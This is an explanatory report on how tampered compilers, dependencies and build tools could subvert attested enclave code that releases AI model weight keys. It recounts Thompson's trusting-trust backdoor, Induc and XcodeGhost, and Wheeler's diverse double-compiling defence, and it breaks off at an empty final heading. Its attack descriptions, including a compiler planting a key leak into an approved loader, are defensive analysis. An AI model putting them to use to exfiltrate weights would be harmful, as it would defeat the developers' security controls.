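# Compiler, dependency and toolchain subversion of attested enclave code

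## What attestation proves about the code that handles model weights

Confidential computing runs a program so that the computer's owner cannot look inside it. AI developers can use it to protect a model's weights. They encrypt the weights, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a program whose cryptographic hash they have approved, running in memory that the hardware shields. The hash identifies the program but does not show whether it is safe. An attacker can therefore tamper with the compiler, a library or a packaging tool before the program is hashed. If the developers approve the resulting hash, the key service releases the key to a program that leaks the weights, and the hardware shields that program from inspection.

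The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) explains why it singles them out from the rest of an AI system. They condense everything that went into training, which cost a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies them pays none of this and needs only the model's architecture, or layout, which is hard to keep secret, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A stolen copy also has no usage limits or monitoring.

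Encryption protects model weights on disk and in transit, but in practice they must be decrypted before a chip can compute with them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design for running models under confidential computing, was published by Pattern Labs, a security company now named Irregular, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It sets aside computing on encrypted weights because the known methods are not yet practical at the scale of AI. The decrypted weights must therefore exist on some machine, often one that belongs to a cloud company. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes them awkward to smuggle out, but the decryption key is only 32 bytes long at the 256-bit strength that RAND recommends. Anyone with both the key and the encrypted file can recover the weights.

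### How the key reaches the enclave

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a program or virtual machine whose memory the hardware shields from the machine's operator and operating system. The hardware also disables debugging features, such as breakpoints and traces, that would let the operator watch the program run. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out such machines, and NVIDIA's H100 and later chips extend this protection to the accelerator, where most of a model's arithmetic happens.

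Someone at a distance needs a way to know what is running behind the shield. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code loaded into an enclave, which the platform computes when the enclave starts; change one bit of the code and the hash comes out different. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that an enclave with a given measurement is running. Key release means handing the key that decrypts the weights only to an enclave whose attestation shows an approved measurement. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic it goes as follows:

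1. A key service outside the enclave holds the key to the weights.
2. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the key service. It has no network access of its own, so ordinary programs on the host machine relay the traffic.
3. The enclave sends its attestation, which includes a public key that it has just generated.
4. The key service checks the hardware's signature and the measurement, encrypts the weights key with that public key and sends it back.

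Only the enclave holds the matching private key, so the host that relays the reply cannot read it.

The program inside the enclave is a loader. It fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them, takes in users' requests and returns the model's answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want it to contain nothing specific to any one model, because the enclave image is not encrypted and anyone could recover a secret from it by reverse engineering. A generic loader can also serve many models and need not change often. But one subverted loader, once approved, could reach every model it serves, a risk they do not dwell on.

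The loader also necessarily has the means to leak the weights, because it has to decrypt them and communicate with the outside to answer requests. The design therefore adds a rule that the loader do nothing with the weights beyond what inference requires. A measurement does not test whether the loader's code follows that rule.

### From source code to an approved measurement

A loader written in C starts as source code, which everyone with something at stake should be able to read. The reference design calls for the source to be either jointly owned by the model's owner and the cloud company or published openly, so that each can check that the program does not leak what belongs to them.

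A program also has dependencies, which are code written by others that it includes or needs to run. An AI loader's dependencies may include a Linux kernel, a ready-made base image, a Python interpreter and a library such as PyTorch, and much of this code arrives already compiled. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty base image, removing whatever the loader doesn't need and auditing the rest.

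A compiler such as gcc turns the source into a binary. A container builder such as Docker bundles the binary with its libraries and files into a container image, and another tool packages that as an enclave image. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the enclave image is a single file in its own format, while on Google's Confidential Space, the builders instead sign measurements of the container image. A loader written in Python doesn't go through the compiler, but the Python interpreter that runs it was compiled. The compiler, linker, packaging tools and utilities that do this work are called the toolchain.

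Finally, an authorized person adds the finished image's measurement to the key policy, the set of conditions under which the key service will decrypt. Anyone allowed to edit this policy can grant themselves the key without using an enclave. Leaving old approvals in the policy is also dangerous. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attackers who bring back a retired enclave with a known flaw, take control of it and use its remaining approval to obtain the key.

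They consider the build environment, in the middle of this path, especially exposed. They call it "a lucrative target for supply-chain attacks" because control of it gives easier access to the enclave that holds the unencrypted weights. An attacker might break into the build machine, plant malware in the template used to create build machines, or interfere with the download of a tool. At the 2016 Black Hat conference, Aumasson and Merino showed that build utilities for Intel's SGX enclaves were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker with enough access to the network could have put malware in them.

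### The gap between the hash and the source

The key service releases the key if the binary's hash is on the list of approved measurements. The hardware's signature establishes that this hash is the measurement of what is actually running. Neither check involves the source code.

If a cloud operator swaps in a different binary, B′, attestation detects the change because H(B′) is not in A, and the key is not released. But if someone tampered with the build before the approved hash was computed, B was subverted from the start and H(B) is in A. Every later check then correctly passes, because the enclave's hash matches an approved one.

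NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers AI inference in confidential virtual machines, lists threats that the technology does not protect against, including a malicious image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code inside the enclave and a compromised key-release administrator. The first of these seems to concern customers' data, since a model provider has no reason to steal its own weights. But the hardware cannot distinguish an image that the provider corrupted on purpose from one that an intruder corrupted in the provider's build system. NVIDIA also notes that in practice the parties accept signed files and measured builds without unrestricted review of each other's source code, and that high-assurance deployments "may still call for" source review, an outside audit or evidence of a reproducible build.

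Attestation alone does not prove source-to-binary correspondence, the property that a binary is what the stated source produces when built honestly. Without this correspondence, auditing the source reveals little about the program that receives the key. If the cloud company builds the loader, the model's owner cannot rule out added code that reveals the weights, even if the source is clean.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer three routes to confidence in the binary:

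- **A reproducible build**, one that gives the same output, bit for bit, whenever the same source is built with the same tools. One party publishes the binary, and the others build it again and compare. Compiling, container building and enclave packaging must all be reproducible for the comparison to work, and agreement means less if every party used the same tainted tool.
- **Binary analysis**, for cases where the build is not reproducible. Analysts check the binary against the source with tools such as BinDiff. This is weaker evidence. BinDiff matches one binary against another, so the analyst first needs a build worth trusting, and must then judge which differences are innocent products of compilation.
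- **A third party's assured binary.** An outside company or an open-source project owns the loader, builds it and vouches for it. That mostly relocates the problem, since the third party has to rely on a method like the other two, and the design itself warns that users must be able to verify the assurances.

### What the security levels ask of enclave code

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 covers professional but opportunistic hackers, and level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, and level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level includes the measures of those below it. When RAND defined the levels, it considered level 5 out of reach for any AI company.

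Level 4 introduces confidential computing. The enclave must resist physical attack, and the key to the weights must be generated inside it and never leave, which is stricter than the outside key service described above. The enclave may run only "prespecified and audited signed code", which outputs the model's response but never the weights or their key. Prespecification and signatures establish which program runs and who approved it. Only the audit checks what the program does, and the requirement doesn't specify whether auditors should read the source or examine the binary.

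Other measures apply more directly to the build. From level 3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and code that touches the weights should use as little outside code as possible. At level 4, changes to the weight-handling interface must also wait at least 24 hours so that more people can see them and object. All software must also meet Level 3 of SLSA, a framework for documenting where software came from and how it was built. RAND acknowledges that SLSA does not cover a program's dependencies or rule out tampered source or a malicious supplier. It adds that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies. Level 5 restricts software to what the organisation develops itself or gets from an extremely reliable source.

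Pattern Labs' design relies on these levels, and the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-authored the RAND report, so agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation.

Later documents add little on software builds. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort to make level 5 attainable by 2028 or 2029, published a first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It confines the weights to "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated networks, each within a single building, and so broader than the enclaves discussed in this report. Only tested and signed code may run there, nobody may write code interactively inside, and the AI chips themselves must check signatures on everything they execute. Critical operations on the weights need two authorised people. The standard does not mention reproducible builds or any check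 on compilers. The closest provision directs organisations to keep the source code, build scripts and tests for custom-developed components, for the stated purpose of continued maintenance. However, the draft covers only measures with long lead times, such as buildings and chips, and its supply-chain rules concern hardware and incoming data.

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a later security guide, defines the technology and lists products but does not discuss how the code is built. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, proposes that US security agencies develop ways to audit both source and binary code at AI companies, including dependencies. Auditing binaries would address the gap. It also proposes that the defence research agency DARPA fund tools to replace insecure dependencies and to prove mathematically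 that software behaves as specified. These are proposals for research programmes, and no developer can adopt them as a build procedure today.

### Who could subvert the build

The two kinds of attacker that matter here are insiders and patient outsiders. An insider has legitimate authority over the enclave's code, build or tools, such as an engineer at the AI company or an administrator of its build servers. An intruder who steals an insider's credentials has much the same access. A patient outsider earns such authority over time, often in a project that the enclave depends on. For example, according to the timeline in a keynote at the security conference NDSS (2026), the person behind an account created in 2021 sent a first patch to the compression software xz that October and added a backdoor to its build script in February 2024.

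| Point on the path | What an insider could do | What a patient outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Loader source | Write or approve a change that leaks | Become a trusted contributor, if the loader is open source |
| Dependencies | Choose a tainted package or version | Release a tainted version of a library, interpreter or base image |
| Compiler and build utilities | Replace a tool on the build machine or in its template | Tamper with the tool in the project that publishes it |
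| Container and enclave packaging | Alter files after compilation | Tamper with the packaging tool |
| Measurement and key policy | Approve the hash of a bad build, loosen the policy or leave a flawed enclave on the list | Nothing directly; the developers approve the tainted image themselves |

An insider has more options than an outsider, but also works under the employer's background checks, logging and two-person approval. Few of these controls apply to a patient outsider. Thiergart and colleagues extend personnel screening to outside developers of critical components, but such screening presupposes a supplier under contract, and a volunteer who maintains a free library has no contract. Two-person approval is also much less effective when the malicious change arrives inside a dependency, because the approvers may see only a new version number.

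## Ken Thompson's self-reproducing compiler backdoor

Auditing the loader's source doesn't show what the enclave will run unless the compiler translated that source faithfully. In 1974 two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, described how an attacker could make a compiler mistranslate source code, using a modification that would survive every rebuild of the compiler.

Karger and Schell (1974) looked for weaknesses in Multics, an operating system that let many users share one large computer. Their report, *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, used the term "trap door" for a hidden way in. A trap door placed only in a binary can't be found by reading the source, but it disappears when someone recompiles the system. An attacker could avoid this by tampering with the compiler instead. Most of the Multics supervisor, its most privileged part, was written in the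 language PL/I, as was the PL/I compiler. A tampered compiler could therefore add a trap door whenever it compiled part of the supervisor, and copy the tampering into the new compiler whenever it compiled itself. Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as simpler attacks, which they had priced at under $4,000, and thought that even several hundred times as much would be "nominal to a foreign agent".

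Karger and Schell did not build the compiler trap door, but they did plant a simpler one on the Multics development system at MIT. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) recounts that the manufacturer, Honeywell, then shipped it to the Pentagon. It was one instruction short of being harmful, and nobody found it until about a year after their report came out. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver source code so that the customer could recompile the system and remove any trap doors. A compiler trap door would have defeated that precaution. The US government's later criteria for its most secure class of systems required developers to generate new versions from source with a compiler under strict configuration control.

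Ken Thompson, who created Unix with Dennis Ritchie at Bell Labs, read about the idea of a self-reproducing compiler backdoor and built one. He described it in his October 1983 Turing Award lecture, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics security, but listed it as an "Unknown Air Force Document" because he could not find the exact reference. Karger and Schell sent him a new copy.

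### The three stages of the lecture

Thompson begins with a student puzzle, which is to write a program that outputs its own source code. The lecture notes for NYU's *Class 25 CS 202* (2021) give an English version, an instruction made up of the words "Print this followed by its quotation" and then the same words in quotation marks. Following this instruction reproduces it in full. This works because the text occurs twice, once as an instruction to follow and once as data to copy. Thompson stresses that such a program can also carry and copy any amount of extra material, which in his attack is the backdoor.

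His second stage shows that a compiler's binary can contain information that its source does not. The C compiler is written in C, so each version compiles the next. C programmers write `\n` for the newline character, and the compiler's source handles it with a rule that amounts to "for `\n`, output `\n`", so the character's numeric code appears nowhere in that source.

Thompson shows how this happens with `\v`, the vertical tab. The existing compiler rejects any source that uses `\v`, including its own new source. The programmer therefore writes the character's number, 11, in the new source, then compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 with `\v`, which the new compiler accepts. The number is no longer in the source, but every later compiler built this way still has it. Compiler writers do this routinely and without malicious intent.

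The third stage combines the first two. Thompson changed the compiler to recognize the source of `login`, the program that checks passwords on Unix, and compile it so that it also accepted a password he had chosen. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this change. So he added a second one, which made the compiler recognize its own source and insert both changes, using the self-copying technique from the first stage. Then he removed both from the source. This is the trusting-trust attack, in which a tampered build tool inserts malicious code into what it builds, including later copies of itself, while all the source stays clean.

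### The attack as a sequence of builds

Russ Cox, a developer of the Go programming language, obtained Thompson's code and ran it on an emulated 1970s Unix system. He published the code with notes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) on his blog, research!rsc. The builds below follow his run.

| Build | What the source contains | What the resulting binary does |
|---|---|---|
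| 1. The clean compiler compiles the clean compiler source | Nothing unusual | Compiles everything faithfully; 10,724 bytes |
| 2. The clean compiler compiles an altered compiler source | Both changes, in plain view | Inserts the backdoor into `login` and both changes into any new compiler |
| 3. The compiler from build 2 compiles the clean compiler source | Nothing unusual | Inserts the same things as the compiler from build 2; 12,918 bytes |
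| 4. The compiler from build 3 compiles the clean `login` source | Nothing unusual | Accepts the real password or the attacker's |
| 5. The compiler from build 3 compiles the clean compiler source again | Nothing unusual | Identical to the compiler from build 3, byte for byte |

Only build 2 needs tampered source, and it has to happen just once, on one machine. Afterwards the attacker can delete the altered file.

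Let s be the clean compiler source, G the clean binary and T the tampered one. Compiling s with G gives G again, while compiling s with T gives T, so repeating the build won't expose the problem. The resulting binary depends on which binary the builder started with as well as the source.

### How the original code worked

Thompson told a conference in March 2023 that nobody had asked him for the code since the lecture. Cox asked for it that September. By then another copy was already public, unnoticed among old tape images that Ritchie had given to a Unix archive. The files date from June 1975.

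Thompson's code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. It uses plain text substitution, which surprised Cox, who had expected elaborate pattern matching deep inside the compiler. The code checks each line of input as the compiler reads it. If a line matches the one where `login` encrypts the password that the user typed, the code appends the backdoor, and the rest of the compiler treats the added text as part of the original source.

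The code recognises the compiler by looking for three specific lines in order and counting how many it has found. The count is necessary because one of the lines, an ordinary loop that reads input, could easily occur in other programs.

Such exact matching is fragile. If someone had renamed a variable in the password line, `login` would have compiled without the backdoor. Changing the first of the three compiler lines would have produced a clean compiler. Changing only the last would have left the new compiler with a call to a missing function, and the build would probably have failed. The attacker has to predict how the source will change, and the run on the emulator does not test that because the source stayed the same.

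Cox also wrote a modern version of the backdoor for the Go compiler. It changed the message printed by a simple test program, and it survived a rebuild after version control showed that the source was clean.

### How people at Bell Labs noticed it

Thompson's compiler also reached a system run by another Bell Labs group, the Programmer's Workbench (PWB), which adapted Unix for the company's software developers. Like most software teams today, PWB had to accept a compiler binary. Ritchie kept adding features to C and then using them in the compiler, so an old compiler often could not compile the new source.

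Accounts of what happened next conflict:

- Ritchie (1982), in *Joy of reproduction*, recalled that the backdoor lasted several months, until someone copied in a binary from another system. He did not mention anyone discovering it.
- A PWB user replied the same day. According to mash (1982), in *Joy of Reproduction*, the clue was a name listed in the binary that never appeared in the source.
- In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Mashey* (2018), Mashey, who worked at PWB, said he thought his officemate had noticed the unexplained function name. Mashey then logged on to Thompson's machine and found the code.
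- Cox concludes from several retellings that PWB grew suspicious because the compiler got bigger each time it compiled itself. Thompson told him that a bug added an extra byte. An earlier account from Cox, in the NYU notes, has someone investigate the growth by compiling through an assembly listing, which removed the backdoor.
- Thompson said in 2023 that the group broke the backdoor by accident and never found out what it was.

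These accounts are from memory. The earliest was written down about seven years after the event, and no record made at PWB at the time has come to light. The user "mash" is almost certainly Mashey, so those two accounts come from one witness, who remembered the event consistently. The surviving code partly supports him, because it adds named functions to the compiler. It neither confirms nor rules out the growth, because Thompson did not keep the faulty version. The assembly-listing story fits the surviving code less well, because the code switches itself off when users ask for the preprocessor's output but not when they ask for an assembly listing.

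The backdoor was probably installed at PWB and probably stopped working within months, but it is much less certain who understood it and when. In both stories of its discovery, the clue was in the binary and resulted from Thompson's carelessness. Even with that clue, mash doubted that anyone would have worked out what had happened if Thompson had not left his files lying around.

There is no good evidence that the backdoor spread beyond Bell Labs. Ritchie promised that no distributed version of Unix had contained it, though he admitted to "considerable temptation" when the US National Security Agency was acquiring the system. Thompson also denied distributing it, in a 2011 email reproduced in *That Time Ken Thompson Wrote a Backdoor into the C Compiler* (2025). According to one rumour, somebody used it to log in as "kt" at the research company BBN. Cox rejects this because the backdoor works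 only for accounts that already exist.

### What the demonstration proves

Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, and that "No amount of source-level verification or scrutiny will protect you". The second claim holds up well if "source-level" is taken strictly. One working example is enough to show that a person could read and understand every line of the source for `login` and the compiler and still run a backdoored `login`.

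The backdoor can still be detected. The tampered compiler was a fifth larger than the clean one, so anybody who compared it with a clean build would have seen the difference. An analyst could also disassemble the binary, turning it back into readable instructions. The NYU notes warn that an attacker may have tampered with the disassembler too, but the analyst can copy the file to another machine and use unrelated tools there. To hide the backdoor, the attacker would have to have corrupted those tools as well.

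Independent tools can check one another, so writing everything yourself, which would hardly be possible for an AI developer, is not the only remedy. David Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, for instance, rebuilds a compiler using a second, independent compiler and compares the result with the original binary. Go's developers have never required their compiler to compile itself. Each version builds with an earlier release, back to one written in C, so anyone can repeat the chain. They still need an existing C compiler to start it, but they can choose which one to use.

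Ordinary controls could also catch the attack when the installed compiler is replaced. In his run, Cox had to log in as the system's administrator to do this. Requiring two people to approve source code changes would not cover that step, but requiring two people to approve any new build tool, and record where it came from, might catch an insider. This would help less if the supplier's official release was already tainted, as in PWB's case.

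An attacker targeting an enclave must also know the loader's source code. Publishing that code, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest, makes this easier for outsiders. Keeping it secret would be a poor defence, because insiders can read it anyway and independent reviewers would be shut out. The attacker could also target a widely used component, such as the Python interpreter.

Thompson noted that he could have used an assembler, a loader or processor microcode, and that tampering gets harder to detect at lower levels. A later case on the Linux distribution NixOS used a utility that was not a compiler.

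### Induc and XcodeGhost

People sometimes cite two infections as trusting-trust attacks in the wild. The blog post *Ken Thompson* (jpluimers, 2016) lists both as viruses that did what Thompson's lecture describes, and the NYU notes call the first "the same attack". Both put malicious code into programs whose authors had written clean source, but neither relied on a compiler that tampered with later versions of itself.

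Induc, a virus discovered in August 2009, infected Delphi, a programming environment for Windows. A developer writing for EurekaLog (2009) traced it from a forum question about an unexplained error. An infected program looked for Delphi versions 4 to 7 on the computer where it ran. If it found one, it altered a copy of the source for a standard library file, compiled the copy and put the result in Delphi's library folder. According to Trend Micro, it compiled the file with the victim's own Delphi compiler. Every program later built with that installation of Delphi contained the virus.

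So the compiler itself was unmodified, but it combined clean source with an infected library. Induc spread from finished programs to other developers' machines, whereas Thompson's backdoor passed from one compiler to the next. Comparing the library file with a known good copy would have exposed the infection, and someone who restored the original file and removed the infected programs could safely keep using the same compiler.

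Even with this simpler method, Induc spread unnoticed for several months, partly because it had no destructive function, according to Doctor Web's *Win32.Induc infects Delphi IDE* (2009). The security company Sophos had received more than 3,000 different infected programs, according to iTnews' *Vendors warn over Win32.Induc virus that attacks Delphi*. Some came from established software makers. eWeek's *Security researchers find virus targeting Delphi programs* mentions the chat program QIP among the infected downloads.

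XcodeGhost followed in 2015. It was a modified version of Xcode, the package developers use to build iPhone apps, and it circulated on download sites other than Apple's. Developers who used it unknowingly added malicious code to their apps, some of which reached Apple's App Store. XcodeGhost could not reproduce through compilation, and did not need to, because app developers download Xcode ready-made instead of building it from source. Developers could have avoided it by downloading Xcode from Apple or checking Apple's signature on their copy. But a genuine signature does not protect against a trusting-trust attack if the vendor's compiler was tampered with before the vendor signed it.

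The App Store episode still closely parallels enclave approval. Apple accepted apps that contained malicious code even though their developers were genuine and their source was clean.

### A subverted loader that passes every check

The compiler on an AI developer's build machine could recognise the loader's source and add code that leaks the key to the weights. Auditors would find nothing wrong in the source of either the loader or the compiler.

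The developer then builds the loader twice, and the cloud company builds it again with the same version of the compiler, downloaded from the same place. All the hashes match, which shows that the build is reproducible, but every copy contains the leak. Cox's tampered compilers also matched one another exactly, once he removed a trivial difference caused by a file name.

Once the developer approves that hash, the key service releases the key to the leaking loader. The leak goes undetected even though the audit was careful, the hash is stable and the attestation is valid. To find it, somebody would have to examine the binary or compare it with one that the suspect compiler had no part in making.

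## David Wheeler's diverse double-compiling test

Diverse double-compiling builds a second copy of a compiler without using the suspect binary, and the two should be identical. The Unix programmer Henry Spencer proposed the idea in a 1998 posting, but hardly anyone followed it up. In a 2004 discussion on the mailing list for GCC, a widely used free C compiler, one participant wrote, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it." David A. Wheeler named the method and tried it on a small compiler for a 2005 conference paper. He generalised it and proved that it works in his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009).

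### Why it takes two compilations

Two compilers rarely choose the same machine instructions for the same source code. Compiling the suspect compiler's source with another compiler will therefore nearly always produce a binary that differs from the suspect one, even if nobody has tampered with anything.

Wheeler illustrates the solution with a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two uncompromised C compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries print 4. The same reasoning applies to a compiler, which is a program whose output is a binary. If two uncompromised compilers each compile the source of a third, the resulting copies of the third compiler will be different binaries, but they should produce identical output when they compile the same source.

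Let s be the suspect compiler's source, A the suspect binary and D an independent compiler, and write c(s, X) for the binary that compiler X produces from s. The test then goes as follows:

1. Compile s with A, and check that the result is A again.
2. Compile s with D. Call the result, c(s, D), stage 1.
3. Compile s with stage 1. Call the result, c(s, c(s, D)), stage 2.
4. Compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

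A compiler can pass step 1 and still contain a trusting-trust attack. The step would catch a tampered compiler that grows with each rebuild, as one version of Thompson's reportedly did because of a bug. But the corrected version that Cox ran reproduces itself exactly, so it would pass. Wheeler likens step 1 to the control in an experiment. If it fails, the testers have not yet accounted for everything that affects the build, and they could learn little from a mismatch in step 4.

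D selected the instructions in stage 1, so stage 1 may be bigger or slower than A and may run on a different kind of processor. But it behaves as s specifies, so when it compiles s, it selects instructions by the rules in s. If A has not been subverted, the same rules produced it from the same source, so stage 2 must match it.

Thompson's compiler can serve as an example, with the sizes from Cox's run. Suppose someone has another C compiler that can compile the 1970s source of Thompson's compiler.

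| | If the suspect is clean | If the suspect is tampered with |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect binary, A | 10,724 bytes | 12,918 bytes |
| A compiles s | Gives A again | Gives A again |
| Stage 1: D compiles s | Differs from A | Differs from A |
| Stage 2: stage 1 compiles s | 10,724 bytes | 10,724 bytes |
| Stage 2 compared with A | Identical | Different |

Stages 1 and 2 are the same in both columns because A compiles neither of them, so the backdoor cannot copy itself into stage 2.

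The 2005 paper covered only this simple case, in which the compiler compiled itself. Often an older version, the parent, compiled the one under test. In that case, D compiles the parent's source, and the resulting compiler compiles s. Auditors must review both sources, although they can read one in full and then only the differences in the other.

### What a match proves

Wheeler (2009) explained in a blog post that the 2005 paper justified the method informally and that the formal proof was one of the main additions in the dissertation. He wrote his assumptions in first-order logic, the program prover9 derived the conclusions, and a separate program checked each step.

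The main result is that if stage 2 is identical to A, then A corresponds exactly to s. By Wheeler's definition, A then does what s specifies, with nothing added, left out or changed. This is source-to-binary correspondence for the compiler, so people who audit its source are auditing what actually runs. The result depends on several conditions:

- D translates s correctly when it makes stage 1. In particular, D carries no attack that reacts to s.
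- The compiler that s describes can itself compile s correctly.
- The testers have the right source, and the binary they test is the one that the build machine runs. A tampered operating system could hand over a clean copy for inspection, so Wheeler suggests shutting the machine down and reading the file directly from storage.
- The machines used for the test, and the program that compares the files, do not falsify the result.

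Wheeler assumes determinism only for a second proof, which shows that an unsubverted compiler will always match. In that proof, the compiler that s describes must give the same output every time it compiles the same source, and s must not rely on details that the programming language leaves open. D doesn't have to be deterministic.

A mismatch therefore shows that at least one assumption of the second proof is false, but not which one. Someone may have tampered with A, but a timestamp, a forgotten build option, an ordinary bug or a few harmless bytes added to the end of a clean binary would also cause a mismatch. Wheeler accepts such false alarms because anyone can compare bytes, but no program can decide in general whether two different binaries behave alike.

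The proof does not establish that D is clean, so Wheeler describes a passed test as closer to a legal proof than a mathematical one. Testers can strengthen the evidence by repeating the test with other compilers.

### Why the independent compiler can have flaws

D only has to translate one program correctly. It may have bugs, or even its own backdoor, as long as they don't affect that translation.

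If a flaw in D does affect stage 1, the likely result is a false alarm. A tampered A would pass only if D inserted an attack into stage 1 that made stage 2 byte-for-byte identical to A. An attacker might arrange this, but two unrelated bugs would not produce it.

Wheeler considers an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which found that programs written independently to the same specification tend to fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Two compilers could therefore share an ordinary bug, and the test might miss it. But a self-copying backdoor takes deliberate, clever programming, so it is very unlikely to appear in two compilers by accident.

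### The test on four compilers

For the 2005 paper, Wheeler tested version 0.9.22 of tcc, a small C compiler by Fabrice Bellard, with GCC 3.4.3 as the independent compiler. Stage 2 did not match. After much work he traced the difference to two defects in tcc:

- tcc can store small constants in one byte instead of four. A copy of tcc compiled by GCC recognised these constants correctly and produced three-byte instructions. A copy compiled by tcc itself missed some of them and produced six-byte instructions with the same effect. The developers had already listed the bug in tcc's to-do file, which Wheeler discovered only afterwards.
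- tcc stored certain decimal numbers in 12 bytes but used only 10, and never set the other two. They held whatever happened to be in memory. A later fork of tcc fixed this, according to Wheeler's page *Tiny C Compiler (tcc or TinyCC) related files*.

Once Wheeler had changed the source to avoid both defects, the compiler and its supporting library matched exactly. This showed that the procedure could work on a real compiler and detect tiny differences. But it was weak evidence that tcc was clean, because GCC had also compiled the first tcc in the chain that led to the suspect binary.

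The dissertation added a pair of small Lisp compilers by Goerigk, one correct and one deliberately corrupted. Wheeler adapted them to Common Lisp and used the Lisp system clisp as the independent compiler. Both binaries could reproduce themselves from the correct source, so the corrupted one would have passed a self-compilation test. In Wheeler's test, stage 2 was identical to the correct binary and different from the corrupted one. The differences were easy to read because the compilers were small, and they showed code that looked for a login program, which a compiler has no good reason to do.

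GCC was much harder to test. Wheeler and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, first tried to regenerate the GCC binary shipped with Fedora Linux. They failed, even with help from a Red Hat engineer, because Fedora had not kept all the necessary build information. Wheeler therefore built a fresh copy of GCC's C compiler to test and chose Intel's icc 11.0 as the independent compiler. Because icc could not easily compile GCC 3.4.4, 4.0.4 or 4.1.2, he settled on the older GCC 3.0.4.

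Some obstacles were simple. GCC recorded the name of the build folder in its binary, so both builds had to use the same name. Its build scripts also used an outdated form of a standard command. The worst problem was how GCC built a library called libiberty. The build was supposed to recompile everything at each stage, but it copied this library from the previous stage, so the finished compiler mixed the output of two compilers. As with tcc, the developers already had the problem on a to-do list. Wheeler changed the build to recompile the library, and then every file matched.

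The match showed that the method works on a large production compiler, though Wheeler excluded the assembler, the linker, the standard C library and the operating system from the test. He had also built the GCC binary himself, so the match gave no assurance about the copies that Fedora's users were running.

### Where a second compiler comes from

Wheeler argues that switching to a trusted compiler for everything would leave testers with the same problem, since they would then depend entirely on the new compiler. If they use it to check their existing compiler instead, an attacker has to subvert both. The checking compiler can also be slow, expensive or missing most features, because it needs to compile only one program.

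Silva and Pereira (2025), in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers*, object that the backdoor may survive if both compilers are compromised. Wheeler agrees, but he thinks the defender has the advantage. The defender can choose D after the attacker has acted, so an attacker who wants to be safe must tamper with every compiler that someone might pick, and each must have exactly the same effect on the suspect. He suggests several ways to make this harder:

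- Use a compiler released before the suspect existed. The testers need good evidence that their copy really is that old, such as original media or several copies that different people have kept.
- Run the test on a different processor and operating system.
- Rename variables or reorder statements in the source that D receives, so that an attack is less likely to recognise it. This would have defeated Thompson's code, which looked for exact lines, though Wheeler warns that an attacker can include many triggers.
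- Write a small compiler for the purpose and keep it secret until the test.

Compilers with different names may still share ancestors. If GCC compiled the first version of D, a tampered GCC could have inserted code into D that reacts to GCC's source. Wheeler thinks this would be difficult because the attacker would have had to plan for D near the start of its development, but he advises avoiding such a D where possible.

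A tampered utility used in both the suspect compiler's build and the test could also alter both results in the same way. Malka, Sharma and colleagues created such a utility for *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026). Wheeler's remedy is to treat shared tools as part of the compiler under test and to run the test on a system that does not use them.

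### Malicious source and the cost of exact matching

The test does not detect malicious code in the compiler's own source. If s contains a backdoor, stage 2 will contain it too, and the two binaries will match. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, which he has kept updated since the dissertation, gives a milder example. In 2016, users discovered that when Microsoft's Visual Studio compiled their programs, it quietly added calls that reported usage data. If the code for adding those calls was in the compiler's source, a match would be correct. Only a review of the source could reveal the problem, and reviewers may overlook flaws that look like honest mistakes.

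An attacker can exploit gaps between reviews with what Wheeler calls a "pop-up" attack. The attacker puts a self-copying backdoor in version 2 of a compiler's source and deletes it from version 3. Someone who reviews only the source of versions 1 and 3 finds nothing, but the binary of version 3 still contains the backdoor because version 2 compiled it. Wheeler therefore advises running the test on every compiler release before using that release to compile anything.

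Exact matching takes a lot of work, as the GCC demonstration showed. Compilers record times and folder names, and the output of some depends on the order in which items are stored in memory. Wheeler describes how Christophe Rhodes worked to make Steel Bank Common Lisp come out the same whichever Lisp system built it. For example, Rhodes had to sort the members of sets because different Lisp systems list them in different orders. His main aim was to remove obscure bugs, which suggests that some of this work is also useful as ordinary quality control.

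Wheeler accepts in principle that differences that look harmless could be ignored, which would take less work, but he warns that it can be extremely difficult to show that a difference is harmless when an adversary may have put it there. He prefers to remove the cause of the difference, or to compare files from an earlier step that do not contain it. For example, with tcc he compared the library before a packaging tool had added timestamps.

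### Uses since 2009

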